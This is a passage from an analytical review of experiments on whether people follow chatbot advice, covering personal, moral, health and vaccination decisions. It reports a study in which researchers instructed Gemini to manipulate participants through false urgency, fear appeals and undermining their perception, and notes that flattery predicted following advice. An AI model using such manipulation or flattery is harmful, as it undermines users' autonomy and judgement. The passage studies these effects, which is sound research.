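In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models with and without an invented profile of the user. With the profile, models offered more emotional validation in all the settings. On general requests for advice, they also questioned the user's view of the problem more often. In debates, by contrast, they became more open to the user's position. The study tested only one model in longer exchanges, and it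 abandoned its own position more often when the challenges drew heavily on personal experience. Another model judged the replies and no real users took part, so the study does not show how people respond to these changes.

### Being convinced and deferring

A person may take advice because the reasons make sense to them or simply because the adviser recommended it. The runner might accept 40 km because the chatbot's explanation of how endurance builds up fits her experience, or simply because the chatbot recommended 40. In both cases her weight on advice is 1. But if her shin starts to hurt in the third week, understanding the reasons for the plan will make it easier for her to adjust it.

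Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two in three experiments that gave people in the UK everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale between the selfish and the unselfish option.

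In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written, labelled as the work of either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. The label made no clear difference, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first tried out the chatbot before it advised them on a dilemma. Half of them got useful answers, and the other half got nonsense, such as a suggestion to manage a group project with daily interpretive dance. Those who got nonsense rated the chatbot's advice far lower, but its later, sensible advice about the dilemma shifted their judgements about as much as it shifted the other group's. People evidently responded more to the particular advice than to the chatbot's record.

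The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons the chatbot gave for its advice. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option, but it gave good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The version without reasons restated the dilemma to keep the text about as long.

- With no reasons, answers became 6.9 points more selfish.
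- With absurd reasons, they became 6.9 points less selfish, so the advice backfired.
- With good reasons, they became about 9.9 points more selfish, according to the averages that Landes and colleagues report.

Advice with good reasons did not move people significantly more than advice with no reasons, and Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly deferred. They think people check whether advice "seems good enough" and accept it if nothing looks wrong. The experiment partly supports this, since a bare recommendation was enough to move people, but it is less clear that good reasons added nothing. The reported figures imply an advantage of about 3 points for good reasons, with an interval from roughly −1 to +7, and at the upper end good reasons would have doubled the effect.

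This result contrasts with the conspiracy experiments, where taking away facts and arguments removed most of the model's effect. The difference may be because people need a reason to give up something they have believed for years, but can accept a suggestion about a stranger's laptop if they have no firm view of it. If so, people should defer to a model more often when asking for advice than when debating, particularly on questions they haven't thought about much.

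Deferring is sometimes sensible, as when a patient who can't judge the evidence on two antibiotics relies on a competent doctor. But the outcome then depends on the quality of the adviser, and people in the second experiment gave little weight to the poor answers they had just seen. They were also judging what someone else should do. If the $100 were their own, they might be more careful about following a chatbot that had already given them bad advice.

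## Do people act on a chatbot's personal advice?

In the advice experiments described so far, people mostly judged someone else's dilemma or decided how to divide a small prize. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, had people talk to a chatbot about a problem of their own and asked them weeks later whether they had followed its advice. About three-quarters said they had. Their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about a hobby.

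### The UK trial

The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults through Prolific in July 2025, and the sample broadly matched the census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or were overdue for promotion. The software then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of GPT-4o for a 20-minute written conversation.

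Eight of the versions discussed the person's problem. They combined three choices (2 × 2 × 2 = 8):

- Safety: half had detailed instructions, such as to check whether a suggestion might be unsafe for this person and to refer them to an expert when necessary. The other half had only a brief instruction to keep the user safe.
- Actionability: half had instructions to suggest specific steps, as a skilled counsellor would. The other half could give any kind of advice, as a good friend would.
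- Personal data: half received the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

Even the versions without personal data received the topic and the person's answer to one question about it. The comparison therefore measures what extra background adds when the model already has that information.

In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice. The return rate was similar in all nine groups, so dropout probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

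### What the 16-point gap means

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, a difference of about 16 percentage points (interval 10 to 22). Because people were assigned to groups at random, this is good evidence that the type of conversation affected what they later reported.

The control group's figure is high for people who were only supposed to chat about hobbies, but GPT-4o made suggestions in about 40% of its messages to them. The researchers' estimates imply that the share was about 90% in the advice groups.

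The gap therefore compares two kinds of advice, not advice with no advice. The 75.6% also doesn't show how many people acted because of GPT-4o, since some would have done the same anyway. Just spending 20 minutes thinking about a problem might also lead someone to act on it. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed a group that wrote about their problems without a chatbot.

The researchers recorded following as a yes or no, so a person who heard several suggestions and tried one could presumably say yes. People in the advice groups had more suggestions to choose from. Suppose a hobby conversation contained four suggestions and a personal one contained nine, and people were equally likely to follow each suggestion, independently of the others. In the control group, 40.5% followed none of the four. The share following none of nine would be:

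0.405^(9/4) = 0.13

About 87% would then have followed at least one, more than the actual 75.6%. This isn't realistic, since some people ignore all advice. But it shows that the gap could arise even if people found each piece of personal advice no more compelling than a tip about a hobby.

### Differences by topic and personal data

People who discussed health followed the advice most often (73.0%), ahead of those who discussed relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. One possible reason is that some health advice, such as going to bed earlier, can be followed the same day, while changing jobs may take months.

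All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, although these topics cover most of the participants. The overall and topic rates must be based on different ways of counting people, perhaps because one analysis included those who never came back as not having followed the advice. The topic rates are therefore more useful for comparing topics than for estimating how many people followed the advice.

Giving the chatbot personal data raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one extra person in 24. The interval for this increase runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The instructions about safety and actionability made no clear difference. The versions with personal data did not give advice more often, but Luettgau and colleagues think these versions' suggestions may have suited people's circumstances better.

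The effect is small, as in the political experiments, though the two can't be compared directly because this one is on the actions people reported and the political one is on their opinions. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that remembers hundreds of conversations with someone might influence them more than one that has only their answers to a questionnaire.

### Serious problems and high stakes

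The researchers also tested whether people are more careful with advice that could lose them a job or end their marriage. They had another model identify the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rate its consequences, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take to carry out. They combined the three ratings into one measure of stakes.

People followed the chatbot's advice in more than 60% of conversations with high or very high stakes. The researchers found no reliable link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, and they conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences.

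That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In the estimate, people were slightly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and the interval only just included zero (−0.17 to 0.01), so the data are compatible with a modest decline. The stakes rating was also based on the most important advice, while participants reported whether they had followed the advice in general. If GPT-4o suggested that a woman leave her job and update her CV, and she only updated her CV, she could count as having followed high-stakes advice.

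The researchers separately measured how serious each problem was, using people's own ratings and a model's. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems. Even for very serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

These findings are correlational, because the researchers couldn't ethically assign some people to have worse problems than others. People with serious problems may be more motivated to act, or may describe their situation in more detail and get better advice. High-stakes advice may also be good, so following it isn't necessarily a sign of careless trust. For example, someone who describes chest pain has good reason to follow a suggestion to see a doctor.

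The same caution applies to the personal traits the researchers examined. People who were religious, younger or more experienced with chatbots were more likely to follow advice, as were those who found the advice surprising. The strongest predictor was whether people said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow it. The model's overall sycophancy was not clearly related to whether people followed its advice, but flattery on its own was.

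### Well-being

The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up. They combined 90 questionnaire items, on subjects such as mood, sleep, work and social life, into a single score. A difference of 1 on this score is roughly one standard deviation.

| Comparison with the hobby group | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All advice groups, straight after | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
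| All advice groups, two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Advice groups with personal data, two to three weeks later | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The immediate drop in well-being is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and only relative to the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues report that talking about hobbies temporarily raised well-being, which may explain most of the difference.

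By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. The interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average advantage for personal advice over a chat about hobbies. But both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both conversations helped a little or neither did. Well-being had roughly returned to its starting level in both groups, so a lasting benefit from either seems unlikely.

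The score may also be too broad to reflect the benefits of useful advice. If a man with a stiff shoulder learns an exercise that helps, his answers about his friendships and his job probably won't change. And three weeks is too short for most career advice to produce results.

People who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than those who hadn't. They also rated the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better. Both patterns were about as strong in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps motivated people both follow suggestions and feel better. The researchers add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it.

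An average could hide harm to a few people, so the researchers looked at short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. About 6–8% of people in each group, including the hobby group, got clearly worse or crossed the threshold that suggests a clinical problem, so the advice probably didn't cause most of these cases. But the hobby group had only about 250 people, and 7% of that is about 18 cases, so a harm affecting one person in a hundred would be very hard to detect.

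### Potentially harmful replies

A separate filter checked every reply before the participant saw it. To build the filter, the researchers asked professionals such as clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to rate about 6,700 examples from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), then trained a small Llama model on the ratings. When the filter flagged a reply, the software discarded it and had GPT-4o write another.

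The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these replies. The detailed safety instructions did not clearly reduce the rate.

A risk of about 1% per conversation is low, but it adds up. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, someone who had 100 of them would have a 62% chance of seeing at least one such reply:

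1 − (1 − 0.0096)^100 = 0.62

In practice, the risk is probably concentrated among certain people and subjects, so many users would see none and a few would see several.

The 0.09% may also be too low, because the researchers reviewed only replies that the filter had flagged. In tests, the filter was 96% accurate at telling safe replies from harmful ones, but those tests left out the middle of the scale. The professionals often disagreed, and the researchers removed the examples with the most disagreement. The filter's accuracy on borderline advice is therefore less certain.

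Nobody in the trial reported seeing harmful content. This result applies to GPT-4o with an extra filter, which Luettgau and colleagues point out is very different from a standard chatbot.

### How reliable is the 75.6%?

The main weakness is that the trial relied on self-report, which may make the 75.6% too high. That would not necessarily make the gap between the groups too large. Suppose a fifth of the people who had done nothing said they had followed the advice, in both groups. The true rates would be:

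- Advice groups: (0.756 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 70%
- Hobby group: (0.595 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 49%

The gap would then be about 20 points instead of 16. It would be too large only if people exaggerated more about personal advice than about hobbies. They might well do so, since admitting that you ignored health advice is more embarrassing than admitting that you never tried a new recipe.

In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, which used a much newer model and did not rely on self-report, advice had no clear effect on donations. The amount people had in mind before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they chose afterward. But the conversations averaged only about four minutes and concerned a prize the researchers had introduced. Someone who can't sleep has a stronger reason to try what a chatbot suggests.

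The UK result is hard to apply to current chatbots because the trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A newer model might give better advice that people follow more often, or it might refer them to professionals more often.

It also involved a single conversation, mostly about fairly minor problems, and the researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution. The results provide little evidence about people in crisis or people who consult a chatbot every night.

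All the participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas in ordinary life many people who could ask a chatbot don't. In the healthcare field experiment *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, and only 17% used it. Patients with access said they were less likely to comply with medical advice. Following a chatbot may sometimes mean not following a doctor, and researchers who ask only about the chatbot's advice would miss this.

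Polls also suggest that people act on what chatbots tell them. FOX 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* describes a Gallup poll in which 14% said they had skipped a visit to the doctor because of information from AI. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF's finding that 58% of people who consulted AI about their physical health then saw a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who consulted it about their mental health. These figures are also self-reported, and the polls had no control group.

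### Five days of relationship advice

People who use chatbots for advice often come back, so a study of a single conversation may miss effects that build up. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people discuss their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They analysed data from 992 people who completed all five conversations.

The software randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first kept no information between conversations. The second received a summary of what the person had said on earlier days. The third received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life events, personality, values and goals. The second and third also had instructions on how to personalize their replies.

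| Outcome | Change per day without personalization | Effect of memory | Effect of survey data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot (1–7) | +0.15 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Willingness to act on its advice (1–7) | +0.08 | 0.34 lower on day one | 0.39 lower on day one |
| Finding the conversation intimate or deep (1–7) | +0.11 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
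| Personal disclosures, counted by a model | +0.16 | Rose by a further 0.10 per day | No clear difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured only once | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The second row is based on agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". This measures intention, and the researchers did not check whether anyone acted. Both personalized versions initially scored lower than the ordinary one, whereas personalization had a small benefit in the UK trial.

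On the first day, the memory version had nothing to remember, but it did almost as badly as the version with a full profile. Akbulut and colleagues mention a possible explanation, which is that both versions had instructions to make very few of their replies generic. That is hard to do well with no information about the person. They also suggest that people may have found it intrusive when a chatbot they had just met seemed to know about them, but the instructions are a more likely cause because the memory version did badly before it knew anything about them.

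Willingness to act rose in all three groups, and fastest in the survey group. The researchers describe this as catching up, but their estimates suggest that the survey group had closed only about half to two-thirds of the gap by day five.

People revealed more about themselves as the days went on, and the number of disclosures rose about 60% faster when the model had access to earlier conversations. Yet people in this memory group didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate than the others. They may not have noticed that they were sharing more, or the extra details may have been trivial, since "I work as an accountant" and a painful memory each counted as one disclosure. The groups also didn't clearly differ in how much they regretted sharing information.

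To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people on the last day for up to 20 uses for a paperclip. Participants believed they would earn 10 cents for each workable use and another $2 if all their uses were workable. They could take ideas from an AI assistant, but the researchers intended half of its 20 suggestions to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Neither form of personalization clearly increased the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. The memory group accepted more of the workable suggestions, by an average of about half a suggestion per person.

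The test has problems. One of the supposedly impossible uses was to replace a compass needle, which a magnetized steel paperclip can do. More importantly, a person who copies a silly idea for a paperclip may still think hard before ending a friendship on a chatbot's advice. Because everyone took the test only once, after five days of conversations, it can't show whether repeated use makes people rely on a chatbot more.

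### Repeated use and advice from other people

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated use affected how people saw the chatbot more than personalization did. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, while the average differences between the groups were less than 0.1 points. People also found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the days passed, whichever version they had.

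The evidence about repeated use is weaker than the evidence about personalization because the researchers randomized only personalization. The topic also changed each day, from describing an ideal relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the fifth. Advice about a conversation you need to have is easier to act on than advice about an ideal, which could explain part of the rise in willingness to act. Varying the order of the topics would have separated the effect of time from the effect of topic.

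By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert such as a therapist. Participants in the memory group and the group without personalization had become less comfortable asking people. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from survey answers seems more like a machine and therefore a less natural substitute for a person. They didn't test this, and they didn't record whether anyone actually asked their friends for advice less often.

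## Can a model change people's health decisions?

In the UK trial, 73% of people who talked to GPT-4o about their health later said they had followed its advice. But GPT-4o had no particular choice to promote, so the trial doesn't show whether a model could steer people towards one treatment over another. Google DeepMind tested this more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro promote one of two food supplements. When told to manipulate people, the model reversed more preferences than written reviews did, but it had no clear effect on whether people paid for a supplement.

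### Choosing between two invented supplements

The whole study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy and investment as well as health. The 3,189 people in the health part believed they were testing an AI health platform. Each chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two fictional supplements for it. One of the sleep tablets worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. Participants marked their preference between their two supplements on a scale from 0 to 100.

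The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. The control group turned over six cards with reviews, supposedly from a focus group. Three praised one supplement and three criticised the other. The other two groups discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five turns, without knowing that it was promoting a supplement. For one group, the researchers explicitly instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency, appeals to fear and making people doubt their own perception. For the other, they instructed it to promote the supplement without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.

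A preference counted as reversed if someone who had leaned towards the other supplement crossed the midpoint of the scale. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a person who started at 40 had to reach 20 or lower. The table gives the share of people in each group, with odds ratios relative to the cards and 95% intervals.

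| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, milder instructions | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reversed | 46% | 41%; 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55%; 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Preference strengthened | 58% | 50%; 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 59%; 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Agreed to consult a health adviser | 20% | 21%; 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 21%; 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 10% | 10%; 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 11%; 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

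When instructed to manipulate, Gemini reversed about nine more preferences per 100 people than the cards did. With the milder instructions, it strengthened about eight fewer per 100 than the cards did. Both differences were statistically significant.

Neither measure of behaviour changed significantly. To get a trial pack, participants had to give up between a fifth and all of their bonus, and about one in ten did so in every group. The interval for the manipulative version is compatible with 9% to 14% of people paying, so there could have been a modest effect that the experiment didn't detect. The measure is also a poor test of whether Gemini steered people's choices, because the pack contained whichever supplement the participant had chosen, and someone who paid may have rejected the one Gemini favoured. Agreeing to see a health adviser is even harder to interpret, since it may be the most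 sensible choice for someone with doubts.

### Health compared with investment and policy

In the investment part of the study, participants divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars or pounds (100,000 rupees in India) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the policy part, they rated a proposal that Gemini or the cards supported or opposed. Compared with the cards, Gemini had more influence in both of these parts than in the health part.

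| Preferences or opinions reversed | Cards | Gemini, milder instructions | Gemini, told to manipulate | Odds ratio when told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |

Gemini also affected behaviour in the other two parts. About 60% of people who had talked to it staked a real bonus on their investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In the policy part, about 40% signed a petition, compared with 34%, but donations did not clearly increase.

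Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker results in health, including that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because participants found reviews by ordinary users more appealing than the analysts' views and search summaries on the other cards. The percentages support this explanation. When told to manipulate, Gemini reversed a larger share of preferences in health than in policy, but its odds ratio was lower in health because the cards there had also reversed so many preferences.

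The cards can't fully explain the results, because with the milder instructions Gemini reversed a smaller share in health than in either of the other subjects. The researchers think its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions and made it dull to talk to. Participants who got this version rated its knowledge of health at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for policy, and found it more repetitive.

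The invented products may have added to the problem. Gemini can draw on many facts about pensions and technology companies, but none about a supplement that doesn't exist. The cards had vivid stories about being "out cold in 15 minutes", and the model couldn't add stories of its own because it was told not to invent anything. If models persuade by stating many facts, this task removed much of their advantage. The result might be different for a real medicine that has been tested in trials.

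It is also unclear whether manipulation itself caused the extra reversals of preference. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked their automatic classifier. In those conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a cue when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions changed opinions about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change. In the health conversations, people also found the manipulative version more knowledgeable and helpful than the milder one, so it may have done better partly because it was less stilted.

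Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or the US to pay for a supplement or ask for an adviser, even though they strengthened their preferences less often.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

*Directional AI Advice* reports an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, the hospital began offering a medical chatbot to randomly chosen outpatients when they booked an appointment, usually about a day ahead. The chatbot was not assigned a side, and the experiment used no invented products. Over the next month, the researchers compared 11,666 visits by patients with and without access who saw the same group of physicians.

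Most patients who used the chatbot described their symptoms and asked what was wrong. They mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot brought up each in nearly 60% of its replies. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but gave no caution with 94.5% of its recommendations for diagnostic tests.

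Outcomes at the appointments followed the same pattern. The first column below gives the effect of offering the chatbot, and the second gives the estimated effect on patients who used it because it was offered. Both are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Physician prescribed any medicine | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
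| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Physician ordered a diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Patient returned within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

The two columns differ because patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the users must account for the whole difference:

4.6 ÷ 0.171 = 27

Physicians normally prescribed something at 87% of visits, so a drop of 27 percentage points is very large for one conversation. The drop applies only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer, and these patients were more often young, male and employed than other patients. The reduction in return visits was only marginally significant and disappeared in some of the researchers' checks.

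The researchers think that patients asked for fewer medicines and more tests, but their evidence is indirect because they did not record the consultations. The effects occurred mainly with physicians who welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent with those who expected patients to follow orders. In a survey, 81% of chatbot users said they had told the physician about the chatbot. Physicians may also have ordered extra tests to protect themselves against complaints from well-informed patients. The researchers consider this less likely, because physicians who insisted on their authority did not order more tests.

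In the survey, 83.3% of patients with access to the chatbot were very satisfied with their appointments, compared with about 86% of other patients, and 84.5% intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with 90%. Only 13% of patients answered, and fewer of those with access did, so these differences may partly reflect who replied. Hospital records showed no clear change in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their physicians ordered. The chatbot may therefore have made patients more sceptical of their physicians' advice without making them less likely to follow it.

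### Where the caution came from

*Directional AI Advice* attributes the direction of the advice to guardrails, the limits that developers build into a model through training and instructions. A developer could face legal trouble if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, but is unlikely to be sued over an unnecessary blood test, which costs the patient or the health system money. One aim listed in OpenAI's published guidelines at the time was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

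To check whether other models give similar advice, the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, compared with 10% to 56% for medicines. The researchers argue that caution would not vary this much if it reflected only medical evidence.

That is reasonable evidence that design choices affect how cautious a model is. It is weaker evidence that fear of liability explains the direction, which was the same in all six models. A careful doctor who couldn't examine the patient might also suggest tests and warn against taking antibiotics without a prescription. Researchers would need to compare versions of one model trained with different guardrails to separate the two explanations. Some of the variation also comes from wording. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may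 prescribe" something, which the researchers counted as a recommendation without caution.

The chatbot's advice changed real medical decisions, although nobody had told the chatbot to persuade anyone. It is unclear whether patients benefited. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be good, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Total spending did not change significantly. Three to six months later, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a visit, a marginally significant difference, but the effect on prescriptions had disappeared.

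### Conversations about vaccination

Vaccination is a useful test because public health agencies already have written material that a chatbot would need to improve on. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Each had a child who had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, or whose vaccination status they weren't sure of. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

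About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups. One got no message. Another read official information from their own country's health agency for at least three minutes. The other two talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes, either in its usual style or with replies of at most three sentences. Both versions had instructions to encourage vaccination and were given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

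The table compares each group's intentions with those of parents who got no message. The differences are measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Changes in intention had a standard deviation of 25 points, so 0.53 is roughly 13 points on the 100-point scale.

| Group | Straight after | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official information | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | Higher | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |
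| GPT-4o, usual style | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| GPT-4o, short replies | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | Higher | No clear difference |

Talking with the model raised parents' intentions, but no more than a page of official text did, even though the model could answer each parent's own objection. In its usual style, GPT-4o wrote 821 words on average, compared with 589 to 680 in the official material, and parents spent over a minute longer with it. The trial provides no evidence that a chatbot persuades people better than good written information that takes about as long to read.

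At 45 days, only the official information still had a significant effect compared with no message. This doesn't establish that it worked better than GPT-4o, for the same reason that the GPT-4 debate trial couldn't show that personal facts had helped.

Dropout also makes the chatbot results less reliable. About 81% of parents in the chatbot groups answered the question immediately afterwards, compared with 90% of those who got no message. Many of the parents who didn't answer had started the session and given up. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, but if the parents who left were those the chatbot had annoyed, its true effect would be smaller than reported.

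None of the other groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. Only 82 parents in the whole trial said their child had been vaccinated by day 45, so the researchers could have detected only a large effect. Arranging an appointment can also take more than six weeks.

Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, which could explain some of the difference between the results. The researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

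### More appointments without more willingness

A trial in China found the opposite pattern, a change in behaviour but not in willingness. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes to either a vaccine chatbot or the usual local promotion. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls, mostly aged 12 to 15. The chatbot used GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. Parents could consult it whenever they liked for two weeks, and it replied as a formal "expert" or a warmer "nurse".

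By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group, a difference of about one family in 19. In the chatbot group, 49.1% had asked a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the other group. Parents in the chatbot group also answered more factual questions about HPV correctly.

Yet the share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Confidence in the vaccine didn't clearly differ either. If researchers had measured only attitudes, they would have concluded that the chatbot had failed.

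Perhaps the chatbot mainly helped parents who were already willing. In this trial, 74% of the chatbot group were willing at the start, while most parents in the other trial were reluctant. A willing parent may only need to know which vaccine is suitable, what it costs and where to book, and the chatbot's database covered all of this. Many parents asked about these practical matters, although side effects were the most common subject.

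The result has two important weaknesses: most of the families counted had only made an appointment, and Hou and colleagues relied on parents to report these appointments. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other, a difference of about one family in 80. The numbers were low partly because the most popular vaccine was in short supply, with waiting times of six months or more, and parents had to pay for it themselves.

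The second weakness is that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the reminders. Coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and these messages may have prompted some parents to book whether or not they opened the chatbot. The typical parent logged in once and spent about three minutes in a session. A group that was sent a link to a leaflet equally often would have shown what the conversation added.

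Within the chatbot group, parents who used it more were about twice as likely to book, and so were those who talked to the nurse. But parents chose how often to log in and which version to consult, and those who already planned to vaccinate may have had more questions.

### Using a model to judge symptoms

A model may change a person's health decision for the worse. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Oxford that gave 1,298 people in the UK written cases, such as a sudden severe headache, and told them to imagine they had the symptoms at home. Participants had to choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed beforehand on the right response to each case.

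The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use anything they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, such as the National Health Service's.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the full cases directly. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%.

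People with a model chose the right response about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 76% higher (interval 45% to 113%). If a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users' final answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 users had left important symptoms out of their first message, though seven of them added some later. Across the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and users often left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, about a third of which were right, and users were little better than chance at picking the right ones.

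The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A study of whether people follow advice would count following the second reply as a success, even though the person could die as a result.

All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but don't know whether their users would also do better. More medical knowledge could hardly help with naming conditions, because the old models already got nearly 95% right when they had the full case. To improve users' results there, a newer model would have to ask for the missing symptoms and make its main conclusion clear. The models had more room to improve at choosing the right response,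 where they were wrong more than 40% of the time on their own.

Tests without real users can't establish whether a model can change people's health decisions. When the researchers used a model to simulate the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. Their results also did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

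The trial was also artificial, because participants read about symptoms they didn't have. A person with a real headache can notice and report things that a written case leaves out. Fear of a real illness might also make people more careful, or lead them to describe their symptoms less clearly.

### Can debate results predict effects on health?

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a theoretical article, warns that "no effect size should be carried over to health" from experiments such as the GPT-4 trial. It treats debate experiments as evidence that a model can change people's judgement, but not of how much it would change a patient's. One reason it gives is that the text of an answer is only one influence on what a person does next. Two chatbots that both suggest seeing a doctor may have different effects if only one shows a button that books an appointment at a particular clinic.

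The supplement experiment is a good test of the warning, because the same model and the same basic method produced results for both health and policy. Suppose we knew only the policy result, in which manipulation raised the odds of a reversal by a factor of 2.10, and wanted to predict the health result. The cards reversed 46.3% of health preferences, which is odds of 0.86:

- Predicted odds: 0.86 × 2.10 = 1.81
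- Predicted share: 1.81 ÷ 2.81 = 64%
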